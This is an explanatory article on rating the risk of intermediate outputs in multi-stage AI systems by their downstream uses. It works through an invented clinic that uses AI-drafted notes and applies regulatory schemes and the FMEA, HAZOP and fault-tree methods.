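# Assigning risk levels to intermediate outputs of multi-stage AI systems based on downstream use

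## Why the risk of an intermediate output depends on what is done with it

A multi-stage AI system divides a job into steps, called stages, each of which takes an input and passes on an output. An intermediate output is what a stage produces for a later stage or a person to use, such as a summary, a label or a piece of code, as opposed to the system's final result. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) describes a common layout in which one component retrieves evidence, another turns it into an intermediate form, a third uses that to make a decision, a fourth audits the decision, and difficult cases go to an escalation mechanism.

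People who run or oversee multi-stage AI systems often want a risk level for each stage so that they know how thoroughly to test each one. But an intermediate output seldom does harm where it is produced. A summary in a database does no harm until someone relies on it to make a decision or take an action, such as prescribing a drug or refusing a loan. That decision or action is the end use. Downstream use is a broader term for anything that people or later stages do with the output, planned or not, such as storing it, translating it, or feeding it to another model. Many downstream uses are only steps toward an end use, and some never lead to one.

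Risk at an end use depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is over a stated number of cases or a stated period. A single average can hide the difference between the two, so a change can look like an improvement even though the worst outcomes get worse. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) simulated a delivery business with three stages and replaced all three with AI. The inputs were assumptions, so the results don't describe a real business. In one of the two simulations, the average cost fell from 12.97 to 11.83, while the average over the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 50.45 to 63.09.

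A stage then gets two ratings. The inherited rating is its risk level based on the end uses its output reaches, before counting any later checks. A check is a test, filter, model or person meant to catch errors between the stage and an end use. The residual rating is the risk level after counting the checks. The rater should record both, because if a clinic or company drops a check, any reduction in the rating due to that check no longer applies.

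### The clinic example

Suppose a clinic, with invented numbers, uses an AI system to turn each recorded visit into a written note. The system writes 10,000 notes a month, and 2% of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change what a reader does with the note. Every note goes into an archive that staff search for past visits, and to a stage that proposes billing codes. Another stage reads 10% of the notes and drafts medication orders. Severity is ranked from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), so 4 is worse than 2 but not "twice as bad".

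| Use of the note | Notes a month | Notes with a material error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search archive | 10,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Billing codes | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Draft medication orders | 1,000 | 20 | 4 |

The design is realistic. Epic, a large American vendor of health-record software, sells a tool that drafts notes and also recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). Notes drafted by AI are also used for billing. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* raises the open question of whether more detailed notes will lead to bigger bills once a coding app processes them.

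The 2% is harder to compare with real figures, because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes (note-writing tools), reports rates of around 1–3% for invented content in studies at the low end, and says that rates vary a lot with the definition. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), physicians rated 356 draft notes from a pilot at one Californian health system in the summer of 2024. They found invented content in 11.5% of the notes, omissions in 18%, and at least one error that they thought could do serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. The physicians were volunteers who judged notes of their own visits, and the tool is two years old, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that 2% is not alarmist.

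If the archive were the only use, the clinic could probably tolerate 200 faulty notes a month, since the usual result is a search that misses something. The same 200 notes can produce wrong charges when they are used for billing. Medication drafts based on 20 notes a month can put the wrong drug or dose in front of whoever signs the order. The model and its error rate are the same in every row, but a note stage that fed only the archive would deserve a much lower inherited rating than one that also feeds medication orders.

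Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about general-purpose models in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. A given rate of false summaries may matter little for a film review that someone reads for pleasure and a great deal for a legal contract. Their draft questionnaire therefore asks what role a model plays in the larger solution. The risk also depends on the content of the output. At a February 2026 workshop held by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), participants contrasted an error in summarising a patient's allergies with other summarising errors, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. They also noted that a low error rate still puts many patients at risk once a tool is used at scale.

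Suppose the clinic rated the note stage in January, when the notes were used only for the archive and the billing codes. The worst severity a note could reach was 2, and the rating was reasonable. In June somebody connects the notes to the medication drafts without changing the note stage. If the clinic repeats its January test, it will still find that 2% of notes are faulty, or 200 a month. But the January rating is wrong from the day of the connection, because a faulty note can now reach an end use of severity 4. A rating is valid only for the uses the rater considered, which is a reason to record those uses with it.

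Vendors do add uses in this way. Oracle Health first gave its charting agent the ability to create orders and added billing codes later the same year, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA tells manufacturers to consider the device rules again with every change to a product. This covers functions that the manufacturer adds. It helps less when a clinic builds the connection itself, because the maker of the note stage may never hear of the new use.

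### Two opposite mistakes

Judging a stage by how it looks can lead to the wrong risk rating. Writing up a conversation or translating one list of codes into another looks like clerical work. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes a widespread false belief that software is less risky. In one of its counterexamples, an error in mapping codes for QRisk2, a calculator of heart-disease risk, affected 270,000 people. Code mapping is routine work, but its output fed an estimate that doctors use in deciding on treatment.

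A smaller case shows the path more closely. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a healthy man in London who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI-generated summary in his record had him down for type 2 diabetes and probable angina, with a list of drugs and doses, and the invitation presumably followed from that. The tool had the lowest class of medical-device registration, the one for things like examination lights and bandages. An NHS representative called the affair a one-off human error: a member of staff had noticed the mistakes but then saved the uncorrected version. Another NHS worker answered that such slips are fairly inevitable when the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. For rating purposes it hardly matters who is right. Either way the false diagnosis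 travelled from a summary to an appointment letter, and a rater who stopped at the summary would have missed it. The man lost little. The same record, with its invented doses, could have served a worse purpose. (This is one incident, so it is evidence that the path exists and no guide to how often errors take it.)

This mistake is easier to make when an output reads well or is correctly formatted. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by a health watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name, and another recorded advice to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given, yet the notes read well. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, the experimenters deliberately degraded the evidence that passed through a pipeline. Its outputs then conformed better to the required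 format, while the stages did worse at the tasks that depended on the evidence.

The opposite mistake is to give every stage the top rating. Overrating a stage is safer than underrating it if that stage is considered alone, but reviewers have to divide limited time among all the stages. Suppose the clinic's staff can carefully check 1,000 items a month, and the archive, billing and medication stages together handle 21,000. If all three stages have the top rating and the staff sample evenly, they will check about 48 medication drafts and can expect to find about one of the 20 that are based on a faulty note. If only the medication drafts have the top rating, the staff can check all 1,000 and have a chance of catching all 20. Reviewers also can't use a uniform rating to decide where to look first.

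Rules based on function instead of use point in the same direction, though less strongly. In 2025 NHS England said that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", as reported in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The MHRA took a different view in July 2026. Under its guidance, a scribe that summarises a visit for the clinician to review is not a device, but an identical scribe is one if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment. A scribe that goes on to order tests by itself is also a device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* now follows this guidance.

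A rater can learn from the guidance's reasoning but should not use its classes as risk levels, because they are legal classes that depend on what the maker says the product is for. Under the same guidance, a tool that arranges information from a visit into medication lists and order sets for a clinician to confirm is not a medical device. Yet in the invented clinic, that kind of use is the reason for the severity rating of 4.

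### Error rate, destination and consequence

Behind both mistakes lies a habit of running three questions together: how often the stage errs, where its output goes, and what happens there. A little arithmetic keeps them apart. For one end use, the expected number of harmful events a month that start with a faulty note is

N × r × e × h

where N is the number of notes, r the share that goes to this use, e the error rate among the notes that go there, and h the chance that an error leads to harm once it has arrived. For the medication drafts, 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 gives the 20 faulty notes in the table, and h is unknown. If h were one in twenty, the clinic would harm one patient a month. Testing the note stage yields an estimate of e. It yields nothing about r, which takes a look at how the system is connected, or about h, which takes a study of how people and later stages handle the drafts.

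The value of e can differ between types of notes, so the figure of 20 is right only if errors are as common in the medication notes as in the rest. If visits about drugs are harder to write up and 5% of those notes are faulty, the figure is 50, even if the clinic-wide rate is exactly 2%.

What counts as an error also depends on the use. Among the errors that physicians reported in the study by Taylor and colleagues, a wrong dose in the treatment plan scored 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 for potential harm to the patient, and an electrocardiogram recorded in the note as an echocardiogram scored 2. For billing, the order might well reverse, because the second error names a different procedure.

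A correct output can still mislead the next stage. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. A model assigns a 52% probability to a harmless stomach or gullet complaint, 18% to muscle pain, and 30% in total to three dangerous causes. It passes on only the label for the stomach or gullet complaint, which is correct as a statement of the most likely cause. Among patients who have that complaint, 0.1% die or suffer a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting the risk of each possible cause by its probability gives this patient a risk of 5.57%, more than fifty times as high. An insurer that pays for a scan when the risk is at least 2% would refuse it based on the label alone but approve it based on the full set of probabilities.

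These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation holds only if the model's probabilities are right and nothing else about the patient changes the risk once the cause is known. These limits do not undermine the paper's general point that validating a stage does not by itself validate what a later stage does with its output. If the label were used only to file the patient under a heading, the missing 30% would do no harm.

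The formula leaves out the mistakes that later stages introduce themselves. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model passed its answer to a medical exam question to a second model. The experimenters looked only at cases where the first answer was correct, and the second model still got some of them wrong. A perfect note stage would therefore not make the medication drafts safe, and a rater who finds a bad draft has to check where the error began before attributing it to the note.

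People may also combine individually harmless outputs on purpose to do damage, but the subject here is mainly error and unplanned reuse.

The rater first lists the output's uses and the harm each can do, then traces how errors pass from stage to stage, using existing hazard analysis methods from safety engineering, and uses the results to rate the stage that produced the output. The rater then gives credit for later checks and separately considers how EU law classifies the component. Once the system is in service, the rater tracks where the output actually goes and revises the rating when the list of uses proves wrong or out of date.

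## Listing the downstream uses and rating the harm each can do

To find the uses of an output, the rater draws the system as a graph, with a box for every stage and for every person, database or outside company that receives something from a stage. Arrows run from each box to the boxes that receive its output. Starting from the stage under review, the rater follows each outgoing arrow, looks at what the recipient does with the output, and continues if the recipient produces something that depends on it. A path ends at an end use or at a recipient that passes nothing on. If a path loops back on itself, the rater notes the loop and stops there.

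Programs that use an output are usually the easiest to find, because somebody had to connect them. People are harder to find, since anyone with access to a folder can copy a paragraph out of a file, perhaps years after a stage wrote it. Less obviously, AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, may keep a memory that they reload in later sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, notes that this memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. An output can also end up in a training set. A later model may then repeat its errors, and nobody will be able to identify the faulty text.

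No single person is likely to know all the readers of an output. Piorkowski and colleagues note that knowledge of how an AI system was built is spread over many people, who join and leave the project at different times. The rater should therefore ask the builders of each stage, before they leave, who will use the output and what it will become part of. Piorkowski and colleagues attach these questions to a model's context. They also separate a task, such as document summarisation, from a use, such as summarising the transcript of a meeting. A list of tasks doesn't help in rating harm, because "summarisation" could describe all of the note stage's work without identifying what can go wrong. The list needs uses that can go wrong, such as "a clinician signs a drug order drafted from the note".

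The rater marks each use as intended, foreseeable or unknown. A use is intended if somebody designed the connection or told people to use the output that way. It is foreseeable if nobody planned it but someone who knows the workplace could predict it, usually because the output is easy to get and saves work. It is unknown if the rater can see that a reader has access to the output but can't find out what the reader does with it.

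For the clinic's note, the list might look like this.

| Reader of the note | What the reader does with it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Search archive (stored file) | Staff look up past visits | Intended |
| Billing stage (program) | Proposes codes for the bill | Intended |
| Medication stage (program) | Drafts an order, which a clinician signs or rejects | Intended |
| Staff who write referral letters (people) | Could copy passages from the archive into a letter to a hospital | Foreseeable |
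| Note stage (memory) | Could read the patient's last note while writing the next | Foreseeable |
| Software vendor (training set) | May keep notes to train its next model, but the contract is unclear | Unknown |

The referral letters show why it is worth following the arrows past the obvious readers. A hospital doctor might choose a treatment based on such a letter, and the text reaches that letter through the archive, which looked like the most harmless reader. If the clinic's staff say that nobody uses the archive this way yet, the row stays on the list with the date they were asked, so that somebody asks again. It also helps to work backwards once from the most serious actions anyone in the clinic takes and ask what text each one relies on.

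Whether a use was intended matters in law, for example for the categories of the EU AI Act, but it should not change the severity. A patient who gets the wrong drug is harmed just as much if nobody planned that use of the note. In *Inherent risk assessment*, guidance for agencies that want to use AI, the Australian government likewise tells assessors to consider system failure, misuse and other departures from the expected use.

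### Putting a severity on each end use

Next, the rater gives each end use a severity level. It helps to write one sentence describing how the harm would happen, such as "the note gives the wrong dose, the draft repeats it, and the clinician signs". If nobody can write a believable sentence for a high level, the level is probably too high.

The levels need definitions too, or two raters will use them differently. Suppose that for the clinic, level 1 means lost time, level 2 a correctable loss (such as a wrong charge), level 3 an injury from which the patient recovers, and level 4 lasting injury or death. The archive then stays at level 1 only while staff use it to look up when and why a patient came in. If doctors start checking it for allergies before prescribing, that is another end use and needs its own row, probably at level 4.

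Although a home-made scale like this is easy to use, it is hard to defend to an outsider. For years, regulators have rated information by the decision it is used to make, and their methods are worth knowing even where they don't quite fit.

### The medical-software grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device* in 2014. It contains a grid for categorizing software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. The rows describe the patient's condition, and the columns describe how much the software's information matters to the decision. Each cell assigns a category, and Category IV has the highest impact.

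| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

A condition is critical if the patient may die, suffer long-term disability or otherwise get much worse without accurate or timely care. It is serious if accurate care matters mainly for avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or if timely care matters for limiting irreversible effects. Accuracy is still important for a non-serious condition, but less so than for the other two.

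Information is used to "treat or diagnose" if a person or a connected device will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" clinical management if it helps to guide the next test or treatment, and it "informs" clinical management if it won't trigger any action in the near term. In IMDRF's examples, software that decides whether a suspicious patch of skin is malignant is in category IV, while software that takes pictures of the patch and tracks its growth, to supplement the information the doctor already has, is in category III.

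Under the grid's rules, if the maker says that the software is for several conditions, the highest category applies. If lay people will use it in a serious condition without support from specialists, the condition counts as critical. If the maker changes the stated use, the software has to be categorized again. Software keeps the category set by its own stated use even when it becomes a module in a larger system.

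That last rule is awkward for rating a stage. If the maker of the note stage says only that it documents visits, the stage keeps the same category even after the clinic connects it to the medication drafts, and leaving the category unchanged was the clinic's mistake in June. IMDRF used the rule because it was categorising products that makers describe and sell separately. A rater inside the clinic can instead apply the grid to each end use, whatever the maker has said. IMDRF also did not intend the grid as a regulatory classification.

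The rows also leave a serious gap for a stage that handles doses, because they describe how ill the patient is, and a wrong output can be more dangerous than the illness. One of the examples is a calculator that works out mealtime insulin doses for people with diabetes. IMDRF puts it in category II because it aids treatment of a condition that is not normally time-critical, but an insulin overdose can be fatal.

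### Where the clinic's three uses fall

A draft medication order guides treatment but doesn't start it, so it belongs in the "drive clinical management" column. That column gives category II for serious conditions and III for critical ones. If the clinic treats both, the higher category, III, applies. If the clinic let the system send orders without a signature, the use would move to the "treat or diagnose" column and the category would be IV.

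**Search archive.** The closest example in the IMDRF document is software that stores past blood-pressure readings for a clinician to review later, which is in category I. The archive is no higher than category I for most patients, though it would reach category II if clinicians used it to inform the care of critical patients. If staff use it only to find old visits, it arguably has no medical purpose and doesn't belong in the grid.

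**Billing codes.** The grid doesn't cover billing codes because it applies only to software with a medical purpose. Billing can still do harm, so the clinic has to rate it on its own scale. If a doctor later reads a billing code as evidence that the patient has a disease, the code has become medical information, so the grid applies and the graph needs an arrow for that use.

So the grid gives category III where the clinic has a 4, category I or none where it has a 1, and no answer where it has a 2. The clinic doesn't need to change its numbers to match, because its levels measure how bad the harm would be at an end use, while IMDRF's categories combine the patient's condition with how directly the information leads to action.

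### What IMDRF changed in 2025

In January 2025 IMDRF added a longer document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, which supplements the grid but does not replace it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) lists both among the group's published documents. Unlike the grid, N81 also covers software inside hardware devices. It contains no new grid, and IMDRF declines to prescribe a single correct category for any device.

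N81 gives a rater a better set of questions to ask about an output: how early or late it comes relative to the final decision, what other steps depend on it, whether it goes to a person or a device, and how much can happen without a person's approval. For the last question, IMDRF describes a range from output that affects care without any user stepping in to output that a user merely considers when deciding. In between are systems that act alone only in certain cases and systems that act unless a supervising user stops them.

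Several of these questions suit intermediate outputs much better than the 2014 columns did. IMDRF now has an output type for data that serves a medical purpose but is not a diagnosis, such as the outline of an organ in a scan. It recommends data-flow diagrams, which resemble the graph described above. It also treats otherwise identical products as different devices if their intended contexts of use differ, which applies the previous section's argument to whole products.

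In N81, IMDRF also widened what counts as harm to include indirect harm from reduced effectiveness, for instance when a person or product receives wrong data, no data, or data at the wrong time. If a search of the archive misses an old visit, nobody is hurt directly, but whoever needed the record has less information to decide with.

IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors if possible. In the formula N × r × e × h from the previous section, that means setting e to 1. The rater assumes that the note is wrong and considers what harm would follow. The clinic can use its measured 2% error rate to estimate how many faulty notes to expect, but should not use it to lower a severity of 4 to a 3. IMDRF also wants developers to categorise software before they add risk controls,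 which is how the inherited rating works.

### Influence and consequence in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates how much a decision relies on a model from how bad a wrong decision would be. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces information for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance does not cover a clinic's notes, but the method transfers well.

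A company first defines the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question, and only then assesses the model's risk. The other four of the seven steps are to plan how to establish that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for that use. Higher-risk models need stricter tests, closer oversight and fuller documentation. The FDA adapted the main concepts from an earlier engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

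According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that has summarised the draft, model risk depends on the model's influence and the consequences of an incorrect decision. Influence is how much weight the output carries relative to other evidence.

In the clinic, the note can have more influence on a use where errors have milder consequences. A clinician who signs a drug order an hour after the visit still remembers the patient, so the note is one source among several and has moderate influence, although a wrong order would have severe consequences. A receptionist who searches the archive two years later has only the note, so its influence is almost total, but little depends on it. The same clinician may remember much less at the end of a long day, which gives the note more influence over the order than anyone intended. Influence depends on how people work, so the rater has to watch them or ask them.

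The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in late July 2026. A final version may be some way off, because high-level departures have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

### Bank models and materiality

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud, and their supervisors expect them to put more effort into the models that matter most. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, under a supervisory statement (SS1/23) that took effect in May 2024. Materiality covers size, such as the value of the loans or the number of customers a model affects, and how important the model is to business decisions.

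In the older American guidance, SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to keep an inventory that records what each model's output is for and whether its inputs come from other models. They also advised banks to consider the risk of all their models together, because models depend on each other and may share data or assumptions. Regulators revise such guidance, so a rater at a bank should check which version is in force.

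An error in a model that estimates applicants' income can affect a bank's whole loan book if a credit model uses the estimate for every applicant. Someone who looked at the income model alone might put it in the lowest tier because it approves no loans. The bank can see this risk only if its inventory records that the credit model uses the estimate.

### Where the schemes disagree

All of these schemes start from the decision the information is used to make, so a rater using any of them would avoid judging the note stage by how clerical it looks. The schemes differ over what else should count.

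IMDRF's grid doesn't account for volume, so a category is the same for ten patients as for a million, while a bank model becomes more material as it affects more customers. In the clinic, the medication drafts rank last by number of notes but first by severity. The clinic's table lists volume and severity in separate columns so that many small harms don't hide a few grave ones, or the other way round.

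The harder disagreement is over whether the rating should count a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. IMDRF's columns partly do, because an output that a clinician considers will often fall under "drive" where an automatic one would fall under "treat". The FDA's idea of influence does something similar. In N81, IMDRF includes autonomy in the description of the software but puts the categorisation before any risk controls. The Australian guidance's "inherent risk" rating is not quite the same as the inherited rating, despite the similar name, because it assumes that existing baseline controls are in place. If the clinic already requires a signature on every order, an assessor following *Inherent risk assessment* could count the signature before the rating starts.

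This risks counting the same check twice. Suppose a rater gives the medication drafts a 3 instead of a 4 because a clinician signs them, and later lowers the residual rating for the same reason. Nobody could tell from the final number that one signature had reduced it twice. The rater should set severity as if the error had got through, and credit the signature only in the residual rating. A category borrowed from IMDRF's grid may already include some of that credit.

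The schemes agree more on how to combine several ratings. IMDRF takes the highest category among the conditions a product is intended for, and the Australian guidance takes the highest rating among its risk categories. Under the Australian guidance, assessors also choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This is a sensible default for a single use, but a rater who applies it at every doubtful point will tend to give every stage the top rating.

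### Severity in frameworks for AI agents

More recent frameworks are meant to rate AI agents, which can act on a wrong output without anyone reading it. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers. Critical covers irreversible harm, with healthcare as one example, and High covers significant but recoverable harm. Moderate covers limited consequences, and Low covers outputs that people can easily verify, such as retrieved information and drafts that a person reviews.

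Such tiers are hard to apply by looking up examples. In the clinic, the medication drafts belong to healthcare, which is Critical, but they are also drafts that a person reviews, which is Low. The archive has the same problem because it is both healthcare and information retrieval. A rater has to judge the consequence of an error in each use, and the examples add little to that judgment.

The same survey rates twelve examples of failures, including fabricated citations in a medical report (Critical) and an agent that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software (High). The ratings depend on how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the failure before it did harm. Syed and colleagues describe the ratings as their own illustrative judgements, not empirically validated scores. They assumed a typical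 high-stakes setting and rated all twelve failures Critical or High. A clinic therefore couldn't use the ratings to decide which of its stages to check first, though they may be reasonable for a catalogue of things to worry about. Because the last two criteria make autonomy and detection part of severity, there is again a danger of counting a check twice.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, that leaves more to the organisation using it. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood, sets a minimum score for each, and concentrates on the risks that reach both minimums.

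They work through two invented systems. The first is a research assistant that searches the web. Of the risks in their register, 38 apply to it. The risk that a malicious website will hijack it scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company sets minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 of the 38 risks. The second system writes and deploys simple web apps. The risk that it will delete files or database tables scores only 3 for impact, in part because it deploys the apps only to a test environment. This company is more cautious and sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 of 48 risks.

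The rating of 3 for deleting a database would have to be higher in a live service. The minimums are a bigger worry for anyone rating medication. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 falls below the minimum in both examples. Fatal errors in drug orders may well have those ratings, so a clinic that adopted either company's minimums could drop its worst risk from the list.

GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* describes a register of 46 risks, each backed by a real-world example or an academic study. Its hazards include errors that cascade because nobody corrects them. Such an example is evidence that a risk is real, but it doesn't show that 4 is a better score for it than 3. Khoo and colleagues leave the empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work.

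A clinic can still run a small test of its ratings by having two people rate every use separately, with the same list and the same definitions of the levels, and then compare results. If they differ on the medication drafts, they can use the higher level for now and write down why they disagreed. Often they will have had different uses in mind, in which case the list needs another row.

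## Following errors through the stages with FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees

The list of uses shows where a faulty note can do harm and how bad the harm would be, but not how an error gets from the note to a patient, what could stop it, or how often it reaches one. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have dealt with the same problem for decades, and a rater can borrow their methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each stage can fail and what each failure leads to. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team looks at what passes between two stages and how it might differ from what the designers intended. With fault trees and event trees, the team estimates the probabilities of the steps that lead from an error to a harm.

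### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table with a row for each way a stage can fail. For each failure, the team records the local effect (what happens at the next step) and the end effect (what happens at the end use), then scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the end effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. A high detection score means the failure easily gets past the checks. Traditionally the team multiplies the three scores and works on the highest products first.

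For the clinic's note, with invented scores, part of the table might look like this.

| Failure in the note | Local effect | End effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a drug | Draft order repeats the dose | Patient takes the wrong dose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Procedure that never took place | Billing stage proposes a code for it | Wrong charge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
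| Wrong reason for the visit | Archive stores the wrong reason | Search misses the visit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 48 |

The wrong dose gets a low occurrence score because only a tenth of the notes go to the medication stage. Its detection score is also low because software and a clinician both check every draft order, whereas nobody checks the archive.

The end-effect column is the most useful part of the table for rating a stage. Someone who tested only the note stage would record "wrong dose in the note" and stop there, but completing the column requires working out what the wrong dose does to the patient.

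The products are much less useful. A team that addressed the errors in order of their products would start with the wrong charges, go on to the archive, and leave the wrong dose until last. The scores are only ranks, like the clinic's severity levels, so their product has no clear meaning. Low scores for occurrence and detection can also offset the highest severity score. The products look more precise than they are, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different results.

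In 2019 two automotive industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook that no longer multiplies the severity, occurrence and detection scores. Instead, the team uses a table to convert the three scores into an action priority of High, Medium or Low. If the priority is High, the team has to find an improvement or write down why the present controls are enough. Severity has the most weight in the table, followed by occurrence and then detection.

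This rates all three failures Low, so the wrong dose doesn't top the clinic's list. The handbook gives even a grave failure a low priority for further action if it is rare and the checks nearly always catch it. If clinicians turn out to skim the drafts and the team raises the detection score from 2 to 5, the wrong dose becomes Medium, with a product of 100. A failure that scores 5 on all three counts is still Low, although its product is higher, at 125.

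The clinic should base the inherited rating only on the worst severity among the end effects. The detection score accounts for checks, so it belongs in the residual rating.

### HAZOP

Engineers developed HAZOP to study chemical plants. They take one pipe, write down what should flow through it, and use a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to imagine what could happen instead. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, describe HAZOP as a way to prompt analysts to think of what could go wrong, whereas an FMEA starts from a list of failures.

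In a multi-stage AI system, an arrow between two stages can replace the pipe. The intention for the arrow from the note stage to the medication stage might be that the complete note of this patient's visit arrives before the medication stage drafts an order. The team then applies each guide word to that sentence.

| Guide word | What it could mean here | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | No note arrives | Patient goes without an order |
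| More | The note gives a higher dose than the doctor did | Overdose |
| Less | The note gives a shorter course of treatment | The illness returns |
| As well as | The note includes a drug that the doctor discussed and rejected | Order for a drug nobody prescribed |
| Part of | The note names a drug but no dose | The medication stage fills in a common dose |
| Reverse | "Stop taking" becomes "keep taking" | Patient stays on a harmful drug |
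| Other than | The note belongs to another patient | Order for the wrong person |
| Late | The note arrives after the medication stage has run | The draft follows the previous visit |

In one of the NHS cases described earlier, a scribe recorded advice about Prozac that the doctor had never given. That error would come under the HAZOP guide word "as well as".

The most valuable rows cover failures where the note itself is correct, such as attaching it to the wrong patient or delivering it too late. The clinic could test the note stage every month, find the usual 2% of faulty notes, and never detect either problem. An FMEA of the note stage could easily miss them too, because they happen between stages.

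HAZOP takes a lot of time. If the team applies eight guide words to four properties of the note (its content, its completeness, its timing and whose it is) for each of the six readers in the clinic's list, it has 192 combinations to consider, although many will be meaningless. It's sensible to begin with the arrows that lead to an end use of severity 4. The results also depend on who takes part, because a software engineer may not know that clinicians often sign orders between patients, and a clinician may not know that two programs run at the same time.

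The method gives no probabilities and no ranking. The clinic can put the severity of the end use next to each row, but it needs another method to estimate how often an error reaches that use.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later point with more than one possible outcome. Here, the starting event is a material error in a note. Suppose the software check misses half of the errors that reach it, and the clinician misses a fifth of the errors the software misses. Suppose also that a draft order always repeats the error in the note.

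| Step | Probability | Faulty notes still on the path, a month |
|---|---|---|
| The note contains a material error | 0.02 | 200 |
| The note goes to the medication stage | 0.10 | 20 |
| The software check misses the error | 0.5 | 10 |
| The clinician misses it too | 0.2 | 2 |

The probability that a note leads to a wrong order is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0002. At 10,000 notes a month, that makes 2 wrong orders a month on average.

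Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The clinician's 0.2 is the share missed among errors that got past the software, which may be harder to spot. If both checks tend to miss the same errors, treating them as independent would underestimate the number of wrong orders and give the checks too much credit. The FMEA's detection score of 2 also looks generous, because in the tree one error in ten gets past both checks.

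A pharmacist or the patient may notice a wrong order before it causes harm. These two checks miss one wrong order in ten. If half of those missed hurt someone, then h, the chance of harm in the formula N × r × e × h, is 0.05, the one in twenty assumed earlier.

With a fault tree, the team works in the opposite direction, from the bad outcome, here a wrong signed order, back to everything that could cause it. Causes meet at "and" junctions, where all of them have to occur, or at "or" junctions, where one is enough. For the clinic, a wrong order requires a wrong draft *and* a miss by the software *and* a miss by the clinician. A draft is wrong if the note was wrong *or* the drafting stage made its own mistake.

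The event tree left out that last cause because it started from a faulty note. Suppose the drafting stage introduces an error in 0.5% of its drafts. That is 5 of the 1,000 drafts a month, and after the same two checks it adds 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 wrong orders. The total is then 2.5 a month. (Simple addition counts a draft twice if both stages got it wrong, but that happens only about once in ten months.)

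The clinic can compare some of these numbers with its own records. If the estimates are right, the software should stop 12 or 13 wrong drafts a month, and clinicians should correct about 10 more. If the clinicians correct only 2, at least one number in the tree is wrong. Either fewer drafts contain errors than the clinic thought, or the software catches more of them, or the clinicians are missing most of the errors that reach them. The last possibility is dangerous, so the clinic shouldn't assume that few corrections are a good sign until it has planted some errors and checked whether the software or the clinicians catch them.

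Varying the inputs also helps. If 5% of the medication notes are faulty instead of 2%, the note stage causes 5 wrong orders a month and the total rises to 5.5.

### Which stage matters most

Reliability engineers use importance measures to compare how much different parts contribute to a bad outcome. Two of the most common measures produce very different results for the clinic.

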